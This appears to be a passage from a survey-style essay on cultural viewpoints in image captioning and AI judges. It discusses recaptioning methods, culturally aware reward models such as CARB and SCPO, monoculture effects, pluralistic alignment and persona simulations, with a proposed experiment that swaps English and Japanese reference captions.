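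The last option is to rely on a fair procedure. Sen describes two versions from political philosophy. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own advantages and disadvantages, and Thomas Scanlon looked for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People who did not know whether they would be the user, the person in the picture or a member of the minority would have reason to protect all three.

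They could do so by letting different considerations govern different parts of a description. The description's purpose would come first where it is known, and users could ask for a different emphasis. The people depicted would have particular authority over names and meanings. Majority taste would decide only what remained. None of these considerations would justify a false statement or a degrading omission. This arrangement is open to dispute, but easier to defend than letting the cheapest judge decide by default.

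### When many systems share one judge

A default that is acceptable in one system can do more harm if every system adopts it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study two firms that hire in turn from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either a shared algorithm or its own evaluator. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, so both firms may choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms can still make worse hires overall than if both had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm relies on the same ranking as the first, including its mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining applicants independently.

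The theorem does not apply directly to captioning systems, because they don't compete for applicants. But they can also lose the benefit of independent errors. Suppose each of three systems omits an important detail in 20% of pictures. If their omissions are independent, all three omit it in only 0.8% of pictures. If training with a shared judge leads all three to omit it in the same 10% of pictures, each system omits it half as often as before, but a person who consults all three will miss it more than 12 times as often.

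UnifiedReward and *MSRL* both reuse LLaVA-Hound's verdicts, which shows how one judge's tendencies can spread. A user who dislikes one model's default can normally try another, but this does not help if the same judge shaped both. Developers therefore have a reason to preserve different defaults even when one seems slightly better on its own.

### The objection that this stereotypes people

Keeping different defaults usually means sorting people by nation or language, which may be the most serious objection to the approach. Differences among people in the same country are often larger than the difference between two countries' averages. A model that began every description for Japanese users with the background would be applying the averages of a few groups of students to more than 100 million people. If those descriptions later became training data, the model's own output would appear to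 support the stereotype.

Sen gives developers a philosophical reason to be cautious about inferring what people think from where they live. In a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, many people may believe that women lack the skill. But living there does not force anyone to believe it, and some of the belief's critics live there too. According to *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023), Sen also argues that people have many affiliations and should be free to decide, with reasons, how much each one matters to them.

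However, removing the labels would not remove the viewpoints. If all of a dataset's raters come from one country, leaving that unrecorded only prevents anyone from finding out that other people were missing. The best reply to the objection is that developers can use group labels to check whom a dataset includes without using them to predict what an individual wants. For example, a developer might recruit raters in Ghana because the dataset has none, then let a Ghanaian user choose any style of description.

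This reply only solves part of the problem. Once labels exist, somebody may use them for prediction, and broad ones like DIVE's ethnic categories can mislead even in an audit. Belonging to a group also isn't simply a matter of choice. *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* reports the criticism that Sen's general approach stresses freedom to choose more than the need to belong. Some people will want a model to recognize their community's way of describing things without being told about it first.

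### Three forms of pluralism

If no single default suits everyone, a model could reflect several viewpoints in its answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to do this.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, either separately or combined into one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. For a photograph of a wedding, the model might describe a white dress as suggesting a bride in some traditions and mourning in others. This works well when a picture has a few competing interpretations, but badly for deciding what to emphasize, because a caption can mention only one thing first. Someone also still has to decide which answers are reasonable.

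A steerable model faithfully adopts a viewpoint when someone asks for it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steering and also includes personalization. Steering respects a user's own choice, which makes it the best answer to the worry about stereotypes. But the model may only imitate the surface of a viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions by organizations, found that in one domain models could reach similar output accuracy while differing greatly in how well their decision process matched the organization's. Similarly, if asked to describe a scene as a Japanese speaker would, a model might mention the background first but still pick out the same details.

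In the third form, distributional pluralism, the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a target population. If 60% of people would mention the family first and 40% the river, the model would mention each first at those rates. A standard DPO run is unlikely to achieve this, because a small $\beta$ pushes the model towards giving the majority's answer almost every time.

Matching the population's proportions can satisfy fewer individual requests than always following the majority. Suppose 60% of users always want the family mentioned first and 40% always want the other opening. A model that always mentions the family first satisfies 60% of requests, but none from the minority. A model that uses each opening in proportion to its popularity satisfies $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of requests, including 40% of the minority's. A user who asks it twice may also get different emphases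 for no apparent reason. Distributional pluralism therefore makes more sense for a large collection of training captions than for one person's assistant.

Steering suits the assistant better because its users can say what they want. Users who say nothing still need a default, and the developer has to choose it on some basis other than users' requests.

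## Ways to keep several viewpoints in the data

A model can describe a picture differently at a user's request only if it has learned how. Developers can add examples of other viewpoints to the captions, the factual questions used in training, or the judges' verdicts. Each adds something different, but so far none preserves a viewpoint all the way from the original description to the trained model.

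### Rewriting English captions before translation

Native captions are scarce, so Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, tried to make a small number go further. They had a main set of photographs with English captions, and a reference set of 9,666 other photographs that each had an English caption and a native one in Japanese or German. Their method has four steps:

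1. For each photograph in the main set, a program finds the most similar photograph in the reference set.
2. Google Translate turns the native caption of that similar photograph into English.
3. Llama 3.2, an open vision-language model, receives the main photograph, its English caption and both captions of the similar one. It rewrites the English caption with similar changes in style, detail and the words for objects, provided they fit the picture.
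4. A translation model turns the new caption into Japanese or German.

In one example from the reference set, the English caption describes a person riding a snowboard down a hill, while the Japanese caption describes a person in blue clothing snowboarding on the snow. Given a photograph of a skier, Llama also mentioned clothing, describing someone in a red hat skiing on the snow.

Buettner and colleagues used the new captions to tune mCLIP, a model that matches images with text in several languages but does not write captions. They tested whether it could find the right photograph for a native caption and the right caption for a photograph. Mean recall is the average rate at which the correct match appears among the top one, five or ten results, in both directions:

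| Training captions | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| English captions, translated | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| With added paraphrases | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| With added rewrites based on the image alone | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| With added rewrites guided by native captions | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| With all three additions | 42.0 | |
| Native captions only | 44.7 | 38.8 |

Together, the three additions raised the Japanese score by 3.5 points, closing a little over half of the gap to native captions. Rewrites guided by native examples gained 2.7 points, but rewrites made without any still gained 1.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from more varied captions, and a smaller part from Japanese habits of description.

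Guided rewriting matched the score of native captions in German, but it did not reduce the number of native captions needed. The German training set had 9,666 photographs, as many as the native captions that guided the rewriting, so a developer could have trained on those captions directly and expected about the same score. Guided rewriting did reduce the number needed in Japanese, where 9,666 native captions guided the rewriting of 73,117 English ones.

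The researchers also collected the cases that a model trained on native captions got right and one trained on translations got wrong. On these cases, guided rewriting scored 13.9 in German and 15.1 in Japanese, which was 4.7 and 3.7 points higher than paraphrasing. The models trained on native captions scored 55.0 in German and 58.9 in Japanese. Those two scores are inflated because the cases were ones these models had solved, but rewriting still left most of the errors uncorrected.

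Examples from one language did not reliably help another. With Japanese examples, guided rewriting did worse than unguided rewriting on Chinese and Czech captions, so each language may need its own native captions. The method also uses translation twice, so it is less useful where translation is poor. In *AFRICAPTION* (2025), native speakers rated English captions translated into African languages. About a third of the Igbo ratings were 9 or 10, but about a fifth were between 1 and 3.

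The experiment does not show whether a model trained this way would write like a Japanese describer, because mCLIP only has to recognize such descriptions. Llama also selects which details to add, so its perceptual default may affect every rewritten caption.

### The cost and benefit of native captions

Huang and colleagues estimate that commercial human annotators charge $5 to $10 per image for a set of detailed English captions. Their own process uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write captions and Gemini to add scoring criteria, and costs about 1.3 cents per image. At $5 to $10 per image, native captions would cost between $48,000 and $97,000 for the 9,666 reference photographs, and between $366,000 and $731,000 for all 73,117 Japanese training photographs. Single-sentence captions should cost much less, but the larger set would still cost more than seven times as much as the smaller one.

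The platform in *DenseAnnotate* has people talk about a picture in their native language for at least a minute. The paper cites earlier research in which speaking instead of typing made annotation 40% faster. Its English captions average 820 characters, compared with 52 for COCO's.

The researchers tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on Chinese people's descriptions of 600 images related to Chinese culture. Three native speakers then compared its captions of 31 other images with those of the untuned model. The raters more often preferred the tuned model's captions for recognizing, explaining and richly describing cultural elements. This suggests that a few hundred native descriptions can make a visible difference. But the test was small and did not include a model tuned on 600 translated descriptions, so the raters may simply have liked fuller captions.

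*DenseAnnotate* also uses GPT-4o to merge several people's transcripts into one caption. This removes repetition, but it leaves the final selection of content to GPT-4o. The platform stores the transcripts, so a developer could train on them separately and preserve the differences between speakers.

Training methods can also reduce the benefit of native captions. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes a conflict between language neutrality and cultural awareness. Many models learn to represent a caption and its translation in the same way, which helps people search for images in any language. But training only on such pairs doesn't teach a model that speakers of different languages will mention different things.

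Adding languages also cannot supply information that captioners in every language leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that an image-text model trained with captions translated into English from other languages did worse on reasoning tests than a similar model trained only on English captions. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages omit the information these tests require. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Still, if captioners everywhere overlook a domestic worker in a doorway, captions in 30 more languages will not add her to the data, and the instructions would have to require captioners to mention everyone present.

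### Knowing what a thing is

A model has to recognize a dish or a ceremony before it can use a community's name for it. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with 22 million synthetic questions and answers, in 39 languages, about people, places, foods and other things from 42 countries. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and the pictures from Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. Templates turned the facts into questions, language models improved the wording and added background, and vision-language models discarded questions that did not fit the picture. A typical answer identifies the Taj Mahal as a 17th-century mausoleum in India.

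They trained an existing multilingual model, Pangea-7B, on a large sample of these questions mixed with general training data. The new model, CulturalPangea, averaged 60.3 on seven benchmarks. Pangea-7B, which had the best average among the earlier open models in the comparison, scored 55.3. The 5.0-point gain was uneven:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain over Pangea-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | Recognizing entities | 15.1 |
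| XM100 | Captioning in many languages | 7.2 |
| M3Exam | Multilingual questions | 4.7 |
| ALM-Bench | Cultural understanding | 3.6 |
| CVQA | Cultural understanding | 2.2 |
| MaRVL | Cultural understanding | 1.6 |
| MaXM | Multilingual questions | 0.6 |

Without MERLIN, the average gain would be 3.3 points. On CVQA, Llama 3.2-11B was still about ten points ahead of CulturalPangea.

A model can know what things are without describing a scene as the people in it would. For example, it may know that the fire at a Hindu wedding is sacred and explain this in every caption. A guest might take the fire for granted and mention that the bride's brother has arrived from abroad. The explanation is useful to an outsider, but a guest writing for other guests would probably leave it out because they wouldn't need it.

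People can also describe or rate things differently even when they all know what the things are, as in the underwater experiments and VOIR DIRE. A model could therefore answer every question about cultural objects correctly and still notice the same kinds of details and apply the same standards in every picture.

Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not represent social norms and implicit values well. On ALM-Bench, accuracy rose by 11.5% in relative terms for questions about heritage but by only 0.7% for festivals. The final filter may narrow the data further. Models judged whether each picture matched the cultural context of its question, so an unusual photograph of a shrine could fail for not looking typical.

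### Judges that learn from particular groups

Most work on culturally aware reward models uses text alone. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark with 8,576 prompts in ten languages, each standing for a culture. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language use. For each prompt, a judge must pick the one appropriate answer out of four. The researchers created the wrong answers by giving language models information about a different culture.

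The best judge, Qwen3-235B, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues then edited some answers to see what affected the judges' scores. The strongest judges' scores changed most when an edit altered the cultural content. Weaker judges' scores changed more when the researchers removed the name of the culture, rephrased a sentence or switched languages. A weaker judge could therefore reward an otherwise generic description for containing the word "Japanese".

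The Think-as-Locals method trains a judge to write culturally specific criteria before it gives a verdict. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on three of CARB's languages from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another reasoning judge of the same size reached 75.5% after training on the same data, so most of the gain probably came from the data. CARB has one correct answer per prompt, so it can't test whether a judge recognizes disagreement within a culture.

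*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* (SCPO) instead builds a separate reward model for each country. Oh and colleagues start with a general reward model and the choices of people from one country. They first discard the pairs on which the general model already agrees with those people, because such pairs teach it little about the country. They then weight each remaining pair by

$$W = \min\big(e^{(r_w-r_l)/T},\,1\big),$$

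where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the general model's rewards for the answers that people chose and rejected, and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $T = 1$, a pair counts for 0.37 if the general model scores the chosen answer one point lower than the rejected one, and for 0.05 if it scores it three points lower. Training therefore concentrates on mild disagreements.

These are the percentages of people's choices that the reward models predicted correctly:

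| Reward model | Average of seven countries | Mexico | Only pairs where people disagreed with the general model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6 | 51.6 | 0 by definition |
| Trained on all the country's pairs | 62.1 | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Filtered, without weights | 46.9 | 52.9 | 63.0 |
| SCPO | 62.7 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
| SCPO with adjusted settings | 63.4 | 63.4 | 28.7 |

The reported gain of up to seven points is for Mexico, compared with ordinary training on Mexican choices. The average gain was 0.6 points, or 1.3 with adjusted settings. With Tülu 3, a newer general model, the best version gained less than 0.2 points on average. Some countries had few participants, and only 15% of them were in the test set, so a single country's result may depend on a handful of people.

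The choice of pairs seems to help. Oh and colleagues got an average accuracy of 63.7% when they used the general model's disagreements to choose pairs, compared with 60.3% when they chose the same number at random. But the version with adjusted settings still predicted only 29% of the choices on which people had disagreed with the general model. It mostly kept the general taste and made small corrections to it.

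The weights are meant to limit the influence of mistakes and extreme preferences, but they would also suppress strong cultural differences, such as the one between American and Chinese ratings of Chinese food. One possible safeguard is to give a pair full weight if several people from the same country independently made the same choice.

To apply this method to images, researchers would need people from several countries to compare the same answers about the same pictures in their own languages. PRISM, the source of Oh and colleagues' training data, provides only conversations in English. The answers would also have to be accurate. Otherwise the general judge's choice might differ from that of a country's raters because of an error in interpreting the picture, and the filter would count that error as a cultural preference.

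Chang and Chen's reward model provides part of what is needed, since it takes the image as input and was trained on ratings from people in ten countries. It takes 0.21 seconds per image, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore, so it may be fast enough to use during training. But its training ratings do not show how people from two countries would judge the same picture, and Chang and Chen have not yet used the model to train an image generator.

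### Separate agreement scores and better records

A developer can check a judge for a viewpoint without deciding which viewpoint is right. Lee and colleagues recommended reporting a judge's agreement with each reference pool separately, and it also helps to report its agreement on the pairs where the pools disagree. Suppose two pools prefer the same answer in 80% of pairs, and the judge matches them on 90% of those. On the other 20%, it matches pool A three times out of four. Its overall agreement is then 87% with pool A and 77% with pool B. That gap looks modest, but the judge matches pool A three times as often as pool B on the pairs where they disagree.

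These figures mean little unless the dataset describes the people in each pool. For each caption, the record should include the writer's background and instructions, any example captions the writer saw, and whether the text is a translation. If a model wrote or edited the caption, the record should also include the model's name and the prompt. For verdicts, developers should keep each rater's choice and the pairs they later removed for being too close. Such records would have shown users of UnifiedReward's training data that some of its "human" preferences came from ChatGPT.

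### Swapping the captioner

Records can show whose captions a judge read, but not whether those captions changed its verdicts. An experiment could test this by changing the captioner while keeping the pictures, answers and judge the same.

COCO and STAIR Captions already contain what the experiment needs, because the Japanese captions mention clothing more often and the English ones mention furniture more often. A researcher could proceed as follows:

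1. Choose 2,000 photographs that show both a clothed person and a piece of furniture.
2. Prepare two accurate answers of equal length for each photograph, identical except that one mentions the clothing and the other the furniture. People who can see the photographs check both.
3. Have a text judge choose between the answers using one English caption as its reference.
4. Repeat this with a Japanese caption translated into English, keeping the instructions and the order of the answers the same.

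Let $w_i^{E}$ be 1 if the clothing answer wins for photograph $i$ with the English caption and 0 if it loses, and let $w_i^{J}$ be the same for the Japanese caption. With $n$ photographs, the main outcome is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w_i^{J}-w_i^{E}\big).$$

The second outcome is the share of verdicts that change in either direction. Suppose 480 of the 2,000 verdicts change, 300 towards clothing and 180 towards furniture. Then 24% of verdicts have changed, and the net shift is six percentage points towards clothing, with a margin of error of about two points.

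Both outcomes are necessary because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), adding an image to a sentence that a judge had already labeled changed about 15% of the labels, yet the judges' overall agreement with people barely changed. It is also possible for few verdicts to change but for those changes to fall mostly in one direction. Ahmed and colleagues ran one judge first on captions and then on the images, and 97.9% of the verdicts were the same. Of the 255 that differed, the judge found a fault only when given the caption in 162 cases and only when given the image in 93. The judge's task was to detect answers to blank or unrelated pictures, where captions should matter less than in a choice between two true descriptions.

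The experiment also needs two controls. The first would replace the English caption with another person's English caption of the same photograph, to measure how much verdicts vary between caption writers. If that alone changed 20% of verdicts, with no overall shift, language would not explain most of the 24%. The second would translate the English caption into Japanese and back, to measure how much translation contributes to the changes.

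The judge should stay the same throughout. In *CapProbe* (2026), three text judges answered questions from the same captions, and accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions ranged from 43% to 78% depending on the judge. The judge should also be unrelated to any model that helped write the answers, because Koyama and colleagues found that models favor their own captions.

The researcher can predict the shift before running the judge. In the earlier example of the baby and the bridge, an answer's win rate depended on the difference between two mention rates. If the Japanese captions mention clothing eight percentage points more often than the English ones and furniture four points less often, the same reasoning predicts a shift of six points, half the combined twelve-point change. A much smaller shift would suggest that the judge accepts plausible details that its reference leaves out.

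Even a six-point difference could matter after training. Suppose the clothing answer won 47% of the time with English captions and 53% with Japanese ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum would divide the odds of mentioning clothing over furniture by 3.3 for the English captions and multiply them by 3.3 for the Japanese ones. To measure the effect of actual training, the researcher could tune several copies of a model on each set of verdicts and measure the entity saliency of clothing and furniture in the captions each copy writes for new photographs.

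A shift in the preferences would show that they depend on who wrote the captions, but not that culture is the reason, because COCO and STAIR gave their annotators different instructions. Developers who use machine-written references could run the same test with captions from two models.

### Asking one model to play many cultures

One model could caption pictures and judge answers as a Japanese person, then as a Ghanaian, and so on. This would be cheaper, but personas and sample ratings did not correct the judges in VOIR DIRE, and research on simulated surveys shows that this approach can fail in two opposite ways.

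In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), Chae, Choi and colleagues had four models answer questions about values and personality as people from several countries. They measured how much the answers differed between countries, as a percentage of the same difference among real respondents. When the prompt gave only the country, the figure was between 184% and 501%, so the models exaggerated national differences. With detailed personas, it fell to between 14% and 59%.

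The detailed personas usually came closest to each country's real answers on standard measures of accuracy, even though they erased most of the differences between countries. Some of this loss came from the method, which drew personal traits from the same list for every country. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would usually have chosen the simulation with the least cultural variety.

Simulations can also erase differences within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models descriptions of real survey respondents and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the respondents' answers. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had tuned on survey answers with DPO, kept half of the human spread overall but only 11% for Nigeria. Making the model's output more random barely changed this.

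A model asked to simulate a viewpoint may also give an outsider's version of it. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites research in which models given a demographic identity more often reflected what outsiders think of a group than what its members say about themselves. A simulated Japanese captioner might therefore mention cherry blossoms because foreigners associate them with Japan.

Tests can't reveal such errors if the same model plays both the Japanese judge and the Japanese user, because high agreement would show only that the model is consistent with itself. CARB has a partial version of this problem, because GPT-4o wrote or translated many of its prompts, stood in for human annotators when the researchers checked the full set, and rated the answers in some follow-up tests. People did, however, revise the prompts and check a sample of the answers. Buettner and colleagues largely avoided the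 problem by using human-written captions both as examples and as the test.

The same human data can be used to check many models. Chae and colleagues need only one set of survey responses for a given group of countries and questions to check any number of simulations. The English and Japanese captions of COCO's photographs could serve the same purpose for descriptions. People mentioned clothing about 2.1 times as often in Japanese as in English. A model whose simulated captions had a ratio of 1.1 would be flattening the difference, and one with a ratio of 5 would be exaggerating it.
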